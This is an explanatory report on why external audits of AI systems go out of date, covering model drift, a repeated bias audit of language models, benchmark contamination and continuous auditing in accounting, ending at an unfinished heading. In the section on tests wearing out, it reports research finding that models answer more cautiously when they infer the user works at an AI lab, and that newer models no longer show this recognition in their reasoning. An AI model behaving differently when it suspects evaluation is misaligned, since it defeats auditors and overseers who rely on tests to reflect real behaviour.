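# Designing External AI Audits That Stay Valid as Systems Change

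## What an external AI audit is and how it goes out of date

In an external AI audit, a party independent of the organisation that builds or runs an AI system assesses the system or the organisation against stated criteria. Employers commission such audits of their hiring software, and developers of large models let outside groups test them before release. Regulators, customers and investors then rely on the results. The practice takes much of its vocabulary from financial auditing, but an AI system may change the week after an audit, while last year's accounts stay as they were when the auditor signed them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion can be accurate when the auditor reaches it and misleading within days or weeks.

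### The parts of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard that is not specific to AI, defines an audit as an independent, documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far a set of criteria is met. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard accountants use for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, requires the auditor's conclusion to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject. Together, the two standards give an audit five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and someone who relies on it.

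Suppose a retailer screens job applications with a tool that sends each CV to a language model and gets back a score. The company that trains and serves the model, and can change or retire it, is the provider. The retailer, which uses the model in its own decisions, is the deployer. The object of the audit is the screening tool as it ran in the first week of March. The criterion is that the share of women it shortlists may be no more than five percentage points below the share of men. For evidence, the auditor submits 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. The tool shortlists 50% of the CVs with men's names and 48% of those with women's names, so the auditor concludes that it meets the criterion. Applicants and the city's regulator rely on that conclusion.

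An evaluation counts as an audit only if each part meets certain conditions. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, require criteria that are verifiable or observable and let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion. They distinguish audits from risk assessments on this ground, since an audit ends in a determination such as pass or fail, while a risk assessment ends in an open-ended list of concerns. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, requires the object of an audit to be identifiable and consistently measurable by different people. The retailer would struggle to meet that requirement because it knows the language model only by a name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of how audits of such models expire, therefore treats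 every audit result as a dated claim, and concludes that a result without a date doesn't identify what was audited.

Evidence can come from the auditor's own tests or from tests that the audited company ran and the auditor checked. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on company-run tests, partly because auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge them. However, this makes the evidence older by the time the auditor reaches a conclusion. If the retailer ran its tests in January and the auditor reviewed them in March, the conclusion is based on evidence that is already two months old.

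ISO also distinguishes findings from the conclusion. A finding comes from comparing evidence with the criteria, and the auditor draws the conclusion from all the findings together. This distinction is useful when the system changes, because a new component may invalidate one finding but not the others.

### Who does the auditing

An internal auditor works for the audited company. A contracted external auditor is an outside firm that the company hires and pays. A fully independent auditor, such as a regulator, a newspaper or a university group, has no contract with the company. Sources use different names for these arrangements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on civil-society audits in Europe, both classify auditors by who hired them but use different terms. ISO classifies auditors by their interest in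 the company, and its "second party" is typically a customer auditing a supplier.

| Who audits | ISO | Cen and Alur | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit staff | First party | Internal | First party |
| A certification firm that the company hires | Third party | External | Second party |
| A regulator with no contract | Third party | Third party | Third party |

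Anyone judging an audit will learn more from who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see than from whether the audit is called "third-party," "external" or "independent." A company can truthfully advertise a "third-party audit" in ISO's sense even if it chose and paid the auditor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "external" for paid audit firms, researchers and civil-society groups alike. Under the definition in *AI auditing* (2024), even the company's own employees can conduct an "independent" audit if they are adequately separate from the engineers who built the system. Brundage and colleagues reject this and hold that internal audit functions cannot give outsiders credible assurance. Lam and colleagues go further and count outside contractors as internal when they work without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

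*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered do not specify an auditor role, and that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

How quickly an auditor learns of a change also depends on the type of auditor. A contracted auditor can include a term in the agreement that requires the company to announce changes. An auditor without a contract usually learns of them from a public changelog, if there is one, but can publish without the company's permission and repeat the test whenever the public product allows.

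### What the auditor examines

Audits of AI have three different objects, and *Auditing large language models* (2023) gives each its own layer: the model, the application that someone builds with it, and the governance of the organisation behind it. (The more general word for an application in use is a deployed system.)

Facchini's study audited models. It gave language models from five providers a startup pitch and a founder profile, changing only the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and how much. The bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools examine a deployed system, the tool an employer uses on applicants. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of an organisation. These audits would cover a company's information security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses internally and never releases.

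Evidence about one object is often weak evidence about another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a part examined in isolation. Suppose the provider in the invented case publishes a careful report showing that its model scores men's and women's CVs alike. The retailer's tool adds its own instructions to the model and its own cut-off score, and a recruiter may overrule the result. The gap between men's and women's results could arise at any of those points.

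The three objects also change on different schedules, and different parties change them. The retailer can move the cut-off score in an afternoon without changing the model, and the provider can replace the model without the retailer doing anything. The retailer's oversight habits may stay the same for years through both kinds of change.

### One date, a series of dates, or all the time

A point-in-time audit uses evidence from one date or one short period. A periodic audit repeats this at a fixed interval, as New York's yearly hiring audits do, but does not cover the time between audits. Continuous auditing collects and assesses evidence automatically, at short intervals or after each relevant event. Accountants practised it long before anyone applied it to AI. Cen and Alur add the ad hoc audit, which responds to a specific event.

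Audit planning can also be continuous, but this differs from collecting evidence continuously, since a company could revise its audit plan every day and still collect evidence once a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a rolling approach, in which the audit team keeps revising its priorities as risks emerge, as a companion to continuous auditing.

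Monitoring is easily mistaken for auditing. If the retailer keeps a dashboard of daily shortlisting rates for men and women, it is continuously monitoring its own system, and nobody independent draws a conclusion. The figures become audit evidence once an auditor receives them, checks that they are complete and compares them with the five-point criterion.

Certification starts with an audit and adds an assurance about the future. A certificate typically runs for a stated term, so it covers months in which nobody gathered evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration. The certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate after a material change, meaning one large enough to require a new review. They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large that is.

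### The object, the test and the criteria age separately

People who call an audit outdated usually mean that the audited system has changed. For language models this happens in two ways, which Facchini calls version drift and product drift. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, for instance by adding a safety filter, while the name still refers to the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that the name refers to.

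The pace of releases illustrates the second kind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. The newest, Neon, replaced the first, Argon, in the Gemini app, as Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). Argon had come out on 30 September. Even an auditor who worked quickly, testing the app in the first week of October and publishing in the last week of November, would have described an app whose model Google had already replaced.

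A new release does not by itself change a deployed system. A deployer may stay for months on a pinned version, a dated model identifier that the provider says will keep referring to the same model. Release dates therefore overstate how fast audits of deployed systems expire. But these audits can still expire within a year. Of four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under its old name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed.

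The test itself can also become unreliable. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they think the user is, and answer more cautiously when the user appears to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Auditors can therefore no longer search that reasoning to find out whether a model recognised the tester. A more ordinary problem is that test material leaks into training data. If the retailer's auditor publishes the 2,000 pairs of CVs and the provider trains its next model on them, a good score may only show that the model has seen the test before.

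Criteria go out of date in a subtler way, and Facchini's data include an example. DeepSeek's older model favoured founders from elite universities mainly by investing more in them. Among founders who got money, the gap was 30,435 euros. For the successor model the gap was 9,403 euros, so a criterion based on the amount invested would record a large improvement. But the bias had shifted to the decision to invest at all, which that criterion would not measure and where the gap had grown from about 7 to about 33 percentage points.

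People can also deliberately change the criteria. If the city extended its rule to cover age as well as sex, the retailer's March result would still be accurate but would no longer be sufficient for the regulator.

The repair depends on which of the three has aged. If the object has changed, the auditor needs to run the same test again, which is possible only with an exact copy of it. Facchini could reuse the wording of the 2025 prompts only because the files had survived. If the test has worn out, running it again achieves nothing, and someone has to build a better one. If only the criteria have changed, the auditor may be able to reassess the old evidence without retesting the system, as long as the records are detailed enough. The retailer's records would not be, because the CV pairs varied only the first name.

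### An old approval and an old criticism

The retailer's tool passed its audit in March, when it shortlisted 50% of the men and 48% of the women. In June the provider redirects the model's name to a successor. The retailer changes nothing and may not notice. With the new model, the tool shortlists 50% of the men and 38% of the women, far outside the five-point limit. The retailer's website still displays the March result, and under a rule like New York's, where an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year, it may keep displaying it until the following March. A woman whom the tool rejects in July will read that an independent auditor found it fair, although the auditor tested it only with the old model.

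Suppose instead that the March test finds that the tool shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women, and the auditor concludes that it fails. The auditor writes the report, gives the retailer time to correct factual errors and publishes in June. By then the provider has retired the model. The retailer replies, correctly, that the finding concerns a system it no longer uses, and declines to comment further. The auditor cannot rerun the old model to defend the result and has no access to the new one. The new model may have closed the gap, or it may shortlist 37% of women. The retailer can give the same reply in either case, because the reply addresses only the date of the evidence.

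Facchini's results suggest that the retailer's reply should not end the matter. The advantage for founders from elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, across five providers and thirteen months, although its size varied a good deal and models were introduced and withdrawn during that time. The results come from a single investment task, so they cannot show that a gap in hiring would persist in the same way. They do show that a bias can persist after the evidence for it has gone out of date, so the retailer would need separate evidence that the problem has gone, beyond the fact that the model has changed.

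Facchini puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an audit result is still valid. This seems right for approvals, because the retailer profits from the March result and can arrange a new test. The rule is much harder to accept for criticism. The critic would have to prove the finding again after every release, often without access, while the retailer could wait for the provider's next update and would not have to respond. Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings should lapse automatically once their key assumptions fail has a similar problem. It is a safeguard for certificates, but damaging findings would lapse too, and the companies they embarrass largely control when the assumptions fail.

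## Measuring how long audit evidence stays true

Nobody can yet say how many months an AI audit stays valid. Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether a model behaves the same way weeks or months later under the same name, and often it has not. Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period in which a result still describes the model available under the audited name, but gives no general figure for it.

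### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early comparison that drew wide attention, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime or composite, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% correct in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. OpenAI offered both versions side by side under dated names, so the study compared two versions and did not test whether one pinned version had changed.

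Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper they were answering showed a loss of capability. The first edition of that paper had tested GPT-4 only on primes, so the right answer was always "prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither was really checking for divisors.

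Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, and the large drop remained (the figures above come from that revised edition). The two teams probably disagreed because they had chosen different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not identify composites from the last digit alone. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version may well have recognised easy composites and guessed at hard ones.

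Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, while developers regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheaper. They concede that this distinction is little comfort to someone whose product has stopped working. It also makes an old fairness audit little more reliable, because whom a hiring tool shortlists is a matter of behaviour. For audits of dangerous capabilities, though, if they are right, a finding that a model can do something dangerous should outlast an update that only teaches it to refuse, while a finding that it refuses could lapse with the next update.

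### One audit, repeated over thirteen months

Facchini retested the same pinned version a year later. The founder profiles in the investment task combined 36 names, chosen to signal gender and one of six origins, with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run presented all 216 profiles to a model 25 times, for 5,400 calls. The three waves, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, totaled 248,400 calls.

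GPT-4.1 was the only original model that Facchini could still audit in the second wave. Between 14 May and 1 June 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the hosting service that Facchini had used. So within nine months of the first wave, nobody could repeat those three audits in the same way.

Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts in both Septembers and estimated nine effects each time: the premiums for an elite university and for women, five comparisons between origins, and two between countries of study. A joint test of whether the nine effects had changed gave F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 200 tries.

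The premium for founders from elite universities fell from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros, or from d = 0.47 to d = 0.37. Cohen's d is the average amount for these founders minus the average for the others, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The premium for French names over white American ones, which was d = 0.30 in 2025, had disappeared.

The evidence for any one of these changes is much weaker than the joint result. No single change was significant after correction for multiple testing when the calls were analyzed by founder name. The 5,400 calls contain only 36 names, at 150 calls each, and calls that share a name are not independent. Counting every call separately tests whether results changed for these 36 invented founders, and the fall in the elite premium is significant on that test (corrected p = 0.029). Analyzing by name tests whether the change would hold for founders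 with other names, and the fall is not significant on that test (corrected p = 0.585). However, the name-level test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more in this premium, so it could easily have missed a fall of 0.10. An auditor can fairly report that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but cannot identify which part of the pattern changed.

The auditor also cannot report why. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model had answered each call, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The provider may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 (version drift) or served a different model under the same name without announcing it (product drift), and the outputs look the same either way.

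### How much a model varies anyway

A difference between results from two dates means little until the auditor knows how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which the auditor measures the difference between two independent samples from the same unchanged model.

Facchini has something close to this for GPT-4.1. The model's elite premium was 0.37 in September 2026 and 0.38 five weeks later, which makes the earlier fall from 0.47 look less like noise. But Facchini repeated the measurement only once for each model, which isn't enough to show the normal spread. Other models were less steady. The premium of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer model, rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of one run.

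Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and the change survived correction at founder-name level. It would be the clearest case of drift in the study, but the October run was abnormal. The first fifth of that run took 48 minutes, and the remaining four fifths took 18. Facchini leaves open whether the change was real or noise.

Other measurements suggest that the rate of change depends heavily on which model name the auditor calls and who serves the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to simulated users who drift into delusion or conspiracy theories. They compared their results from October 2025 with those an earlier benchmarking project had obtained in August using the same model names. In August, the chat version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery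 or feeding the delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the balance had reversed by a similar margin. GPT-4o hardly changed, so a fault in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the reversal. The comparison covers only 14 conversations per model, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers called GPT-5 by an alias, a general name that OpenAI can point at newer versions, so they had none of the protection that a pinned version promises.

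In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a slower pace. They checked 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single company) every hour for over four months, using a statistical test on the models' output probabilities. They flagged 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, about four in ten year-long audits would finish without one. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

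The OpenAI figure is a reason for caution about Facchini's GPT-4.1 result, but does not refute it. The tracking ended in 2025, at most a few months into Facchini's year, and flagged only large jumps. A flagged change also does not necessarily affect the property an audit measured.

An audit can also miss a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training material was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A repeat audit that leaves reasoning on could therefore find no change, even though the model behaves noticeably differently for a deployer who has turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan tested this on one reasoning model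 and induced the change deliberately, so how often it happens in commercial services is unknown.

### The premium survived in a different form

Facchini tested successors from the same providers in place of the models that were no longer available. Every successor still showed the elite premium, but the premium's size depended on the unit of measurement.

| Provider | Older model | Successor | Premium in euros, older to successor | Premium as d, older to successor |
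|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 to 24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 to 21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4 | 31,421 to 75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 to 19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled when measured as d, because the newer model's amounts varied much less and the same difference in euros therefore gave a larger d. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros, while its d fell slightly. Neither company's premium in euros changed significantly after correction, but an auditor who had not chosen the unit beforehand could have reported that either company had improved or worsened.

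Facchini measured both OpenAI models on the same day in September 2026, but the older figures for the other three providers date from September 2025. The differences for those three therefore reflect both a new model and a year of elapsed time.

DeepSeek's change was the largest, and it was the only change in the elite premium that remained statistically significant after correction across all the pairs. Its successor is the model whose bias shifted from how much it invested to whether it invested. The euro figures in the table count a rejected founder as receiving zero, so they include both effects, and on that measure the gap more than doubled.

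The premium appeared in all sixteen runs, so the evidence did not expire for the harmless reason that the preference had disappeared with the old models. Facchini also tried five other pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. Across six models and six pitches, the premium held in 33 of 36 combinations after correction, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sixteen runs cover only ten different models, because several appear more than once. Facchini also chose the elite premium as a test case partly because it was large and present in all the models, so its persistence is weak evidence of how often other biases persist. The French-name premium in GPT-4.1, found in the same data, vanished within a year. Facchini claims only that the preference for elite graduates is useful to track, not that it is unfair.

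### Where the bias resides and who controls the model

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which sorts audit evidence by where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. The property may be specific to one model or shared by a whole class of models, for instance because they all learned from similar data. The organisation that has to answer for the system may control the changes, or somebody else may.

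If the retailer from the earlier example ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could keep the March audit accurate by not changing the model. But it rents the model, so the provider decides when the model changes and the evidence becomes outdated. If the bias is common to that class of models, the next model will probably have it too, but the evidence will still be about the previous one. Facchini calls such evidence misanchored because it is tied to one model, although the property is more widespread and the retailer controls neither the model nor the property.

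Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence lasts longer than any one model. Or providers could be required to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable, and identify which model produced each response, which would return some control to the deployer.

The theory is useful for sorting cases, but it still has little support. Facchini formed it after collecting the first two waves, so those data fit the theory but don't test it. Only the prediction about the other pitches had a direction fixed in advance. The data also cover only one of the four combinations, in which the property is shared across the class and a third party controls the models.

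An auditor can learn whether a bias is peculiar to one model or common to the class only by testing several models. Even then, evidence about a class is a better basis for criticizing a model than for approving one. Sixteen runs in which the bias appeared are a good reason to suspect the next model, but no number of clean runs on other models would show that the retailer's tool stays within its five-point limit.

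### How much warning providers give

How long the evidence lasts then depends largely on the provider. To check what providers promise, Facchini reviewed the public documentation, policies and terms of the five providers and Together AI as they stood on 29 October 2026.

| Provider or host | Minimum notice for generally available models | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
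| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date on record |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

Only OpenAI and Mistral had both a stated minimum notice period and a known actual one, and each gave less notice than its minimum. Mistral announced on 27 February 2026 that it would retire Mistral Large 2411 and did so on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows a faster timeline if safety or compliance concerns require one, but according to Facchini the company gave no reason. In a 30 October thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

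Two cases are too few to establish a habit. Facchini was the only coder, working with a language model's help, so it is unknown whether another reader would have classified the documents the same way. The dates, however, are easy to check.

All the stated periods are much shorter than the year for which a New York bias audit can serve as evidence, and customers could not enforce them. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of a change. Anthropic, for example, states its 60-day period in documentation it can edit, not in its commercial terms.

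How long a model stays available can also depend on the access route. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers who use a cloud platform to check which retirement dates apply to them. Microsoft, which Facchini did not review, had a more generous rule for its Azure cloud as of July 2025: it would not retire a generally available model until at least 365 days after launch, and would give at least 60 days' notice. This rule helps most when an auditor tests in launch week, because an auditor who tests ten months later can count on only about two more months.

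A model's retirement has a date, and an auditor can treat the announcement as a trigger for a new audit. Redirection, where a provider answers requests for one model with another, is easier to miss. Facchini audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026, and from 8 October Google answered requests for that name with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the audit described the model served under that name for 24 days. Google disclosed the switch in its changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the model's responses would not have seen it, which is one reason to keep version records.

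Version drift may leave no public date. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic did publish the date of one such change. On 1 July 2026, it returned Claude Fable 5 to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. Facchini found no document recording a change to GPT-4.1 between the two Septembers, so the cause of its shift remains unknown.

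### Tests wear out too

A test could stop giving useful evidence even if the provider froze the model. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, in which models try to fix 500 problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. Eighteen months later, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark.

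Engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full set of 500, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks, which means they had been trained on this material. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

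Strictly speaking, only the leak into training data is a form of ageing. The faulty tests were there from the start, but they did less harm while models still failed many of the valid problems. Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, while leaked answers make it look stronger, so an auditor can't correct an old score by applying a fixed discount.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Scores on the new benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a review estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Facchini's audit could similarly lose validity, because the paper prints the full prompt and all 36 founder names, and future models may train on them.

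The setup used to run a test also changes. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still reports results. On 12 February 2026, the group upgraded the software that models use to attempt the problems and the limits on how much text they may process. When it retested key models, their performance improved significantly. Scores from January and March may therefore differ even if the model and the problems are the same.

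## Continuous auditing in accounting and cloud services

Accountants faced a milder form of this problem long before AI audits existed. According to *GTAG 3*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, internal auditors traditionally tested a company's controls (safeguards such as a second signature on large payments) on a fixed cycle, often months after the activity took place. Continuous auditing shortens that delay by having software run the tests, so auditors look mainly at what fails.

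### Where the practice came from

Early designs differed in where they put the auditor's software. Groomer and Murthy, in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989), put it inside the company's programs. Their "embedded audit modules" were code that captured information for the auditor while the program ran, and a separate interface let the auditor read that information.

*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for internal auditors, who had to audit large, paperless, real-time systems. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explained that it copied reports the audited programs already produced, sent the copies to a separate workstation and extracted the figures, leaving the programs themselves unchanged. Audit code placed inside a live system can slow it down, so Vasarhelyi advised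 companies to install such code only when they were overhauling the software anyway, and to use copied reports until then.

An outside auditor today faces the same choice between an embedded module and copied reports. The module gives more detail, but the company's engineers have to install it and then leave it unchanged. The reports are easier to arrange, but the auditor has to trust that they are complete.

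In 1999 the Canadian and American institutes of accountants published a joint report on continuous auditing. *Auditing in the e-commerce era* quotes its definition, under which independent auditors give written assurance in a series of reports, each issued at the time of the events it covers or soon afterwards. Both institutes had also identified continuous auditing as a service that accountants should offer. They were therefore describing an external audit, whereas AT&T had built its system for its own audit department. Most of the best-documented later projects were also for internal audit.

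### One payment, from entry to report

Suppose the retailer from the hiring example wants to catch duplicate invoices before it pays them. On Monday a clerk enters an invoice for 4,200 euros from a cleaning firm. On Thursday another clerk, working from an emailed copy, enters it again under a slightly different invoice number.

The audit software captures both entries, including the supplier, the amount, the date and the names of the clerks. It then applies a rule that someone must review any case where one supplier bills the same amount twice within 14 days. Thursday's entry triggers the rule, so the software records an exception and sends it to an auditor before the money leaves on Friday. The auditor calls the cleaning firm, learns that it sent only one bill, and asks the accounts department to stop the second payment. The auditor's next report describes the exception, its cause and what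 the retailer did about it.

The AT&T system could also catch errors that no single entry reveals. Vasarhelyi calls these checks "analytics", and they compare totals from different stages of a process. In a billing system, a day's figures should satisfy this equation:

billed = received − rejected − increase in invoices held back

Suppose items worth $10.0 million came in, $0.2 million failed the error checks, and the amount held back for later grew by $0.1 million. The company should then have billed $9.7 million. If it billed $9.4 million, $0.3 million is missing, and the auditor can know this the same day without opening any bills.

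The unit of measurement may have to change from one stage of a process to the next. In Vasarhelyi's example of billing for long-distance calls, the records arrive on tapes, and the company sorts them, matches them to accounts, prices them and prints the bills. The auditor counts tapes at the start, call-minutes in the middle, and dollars and printed bills at the end. For each step, the auditor needs an expected rate of conversion from one unit to the next and an allowed variation around that rate.

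Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The first covers faults in the audit software. The second sends operational alarms to the managers who run the system, the third calls in the auditor, and the fourth warns top management of a serious crisis. Deciding how large a deviation should set off each alarm is harder. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to do it, and would have to learn by running such a system.

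Once the rules are in place, tests that auditors used to run every year can run every day. But somebody first has to describe the whole audited process to the software, and then keep that description up to date.

### What pilots and surveys can establish

Most of the direct evidence comes from pilots, which mainly show that the method is feasible. The AT&T team tried its system on two very large financial systems. The features of one were changing rapidly, so the team began with basic checks and added others as the auditors used them. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) describes a pilot that monitored controls at Siemens, carried out with the company's IT audit department. *Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing in SAP* calls the Siemens pilot a proof of concept and adds its own prototype, which searched a large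 sample of a multinational manufacturer's payment records for one family of frauds, payments to shell companies.

To establish a benefit, someone would have to compare the errors that reach the accounts, or the time an audit takes, with and without the system. Ideally, that person would not have built it. Vasarhelyi co-wrote the account of the AT&T system and the Siemens study. He then wrote *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2008) with Alles and Kogan, drawing lessons from two pilots. The three regard continuous auditing as a rare case of researchers leading a major change in audit practice. They were well placed to know how the pilots went, but they had a stake in the results.

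Siemens later spent money on continuous monitoring. In July 2008 it announced a project that it planned would draw data from 800 installations of SAP's business software and 500 other systems, across 1,300 business units in 190 countries, according to *Raising Red Flags* (Treasury & Risk, 2008). An executive at ACL, which sells such software, speculated that continuous monitoring might have spared Siemens its corruption scandal.

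Surveys of adoption are difficult to interpret because companies use the term "continuous auditing" loosely. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi cite a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of it. *Continuous Assurance as Digital Transformation Enabler* gives the same figure and adds that 56% had partly automated processes, 41% had entirely manual ones, and 3% had automated everything. If those percentages refer to the firms that used continuous auditing, only about 30% of all respondents had automated any of it.

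That may help explain why another survey, of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave a different impression. Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* reports that these organisations understood the benefits but adoption was still low. Neither result shows whether continuous auditing improves anything, because companies can adopt systems that don't help.

Archival studies could get closer to an answer by comparing the number of corrections to published accounts, or the days between the financial year-end and the auditor's signature, before and after companies adopt continuous auditing. But companies choose whether to adopt it, and those with orderly records may do so first, in which case fewer errors among adopters would partly reflect how orderly their records already were.

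### Too many alarms, and rules that are too narrow

The Siemens team found that managing alarms was one of the critical tasks. At a company with 200,000 entries a day, a rule that wrongly flags one entry in a hundred would produce 2,000 false alarms daily. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* warns that so many false alarms can incapacitate an internal audit department, and treats them as a critical obstacle to adoption.

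Alles, Brennan and colleagues responded by arranging alarms in a hierarchy and sending each to the person whose role it concerned. This divides the work of handling alarms, but the false alarms remain. If an alarm goes first to the manager responsible for the problem, that manager may also fix the problem, explain it away or leave it out of the record before an external auditor learns of it. An external auditor would therefore want a copy of every alarm, even those that somebody else handles.

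Other researchers have tried to improve the alarms themselves. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* describes two proposals. Perols and Murthy suggested combining information from several sources, and Li and colleagues suggested belief functions, which express mathematically how strongly incomplete evidence supports a suspicion. The SAP prototype instead displays exceptions in several linked charts so that a person can take in more of them at once.

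A good rule can also stop working when the process it checks changes. Suppose the cleaning firm switches from monthly bills to weekly bills of equal size. Every bill would then set off the retailer's duplicate alarm, although nobody has made a mistake. Giesen (2022) notes that when a process changes, a specialised team has to adjust the software robots that carry out checks. Continuous auditing keeps the evidence current, but somebody still has to notice when the test goes out of date.

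Problems that no rule covers are easier to overlook than false alarms, which at least attract attention. The retailer's software can detect a duplicate bill, but not that the cleaning was never worth 4,200 euros. The AT&T developers had to interview auditors and go through old working papers to collect the knowledge they needed, which was spread among far more people than they had expected.

The sensible remedy is to have software run the checks that can be written as rules and have auditors keep judging the rest. The report then has to state which checks were automated and which were left to auditors, because readers may otherwise take a month without alarms to mean that nothing went wrong, when it means only that nothing broke the rules.

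### Do people behave differently?

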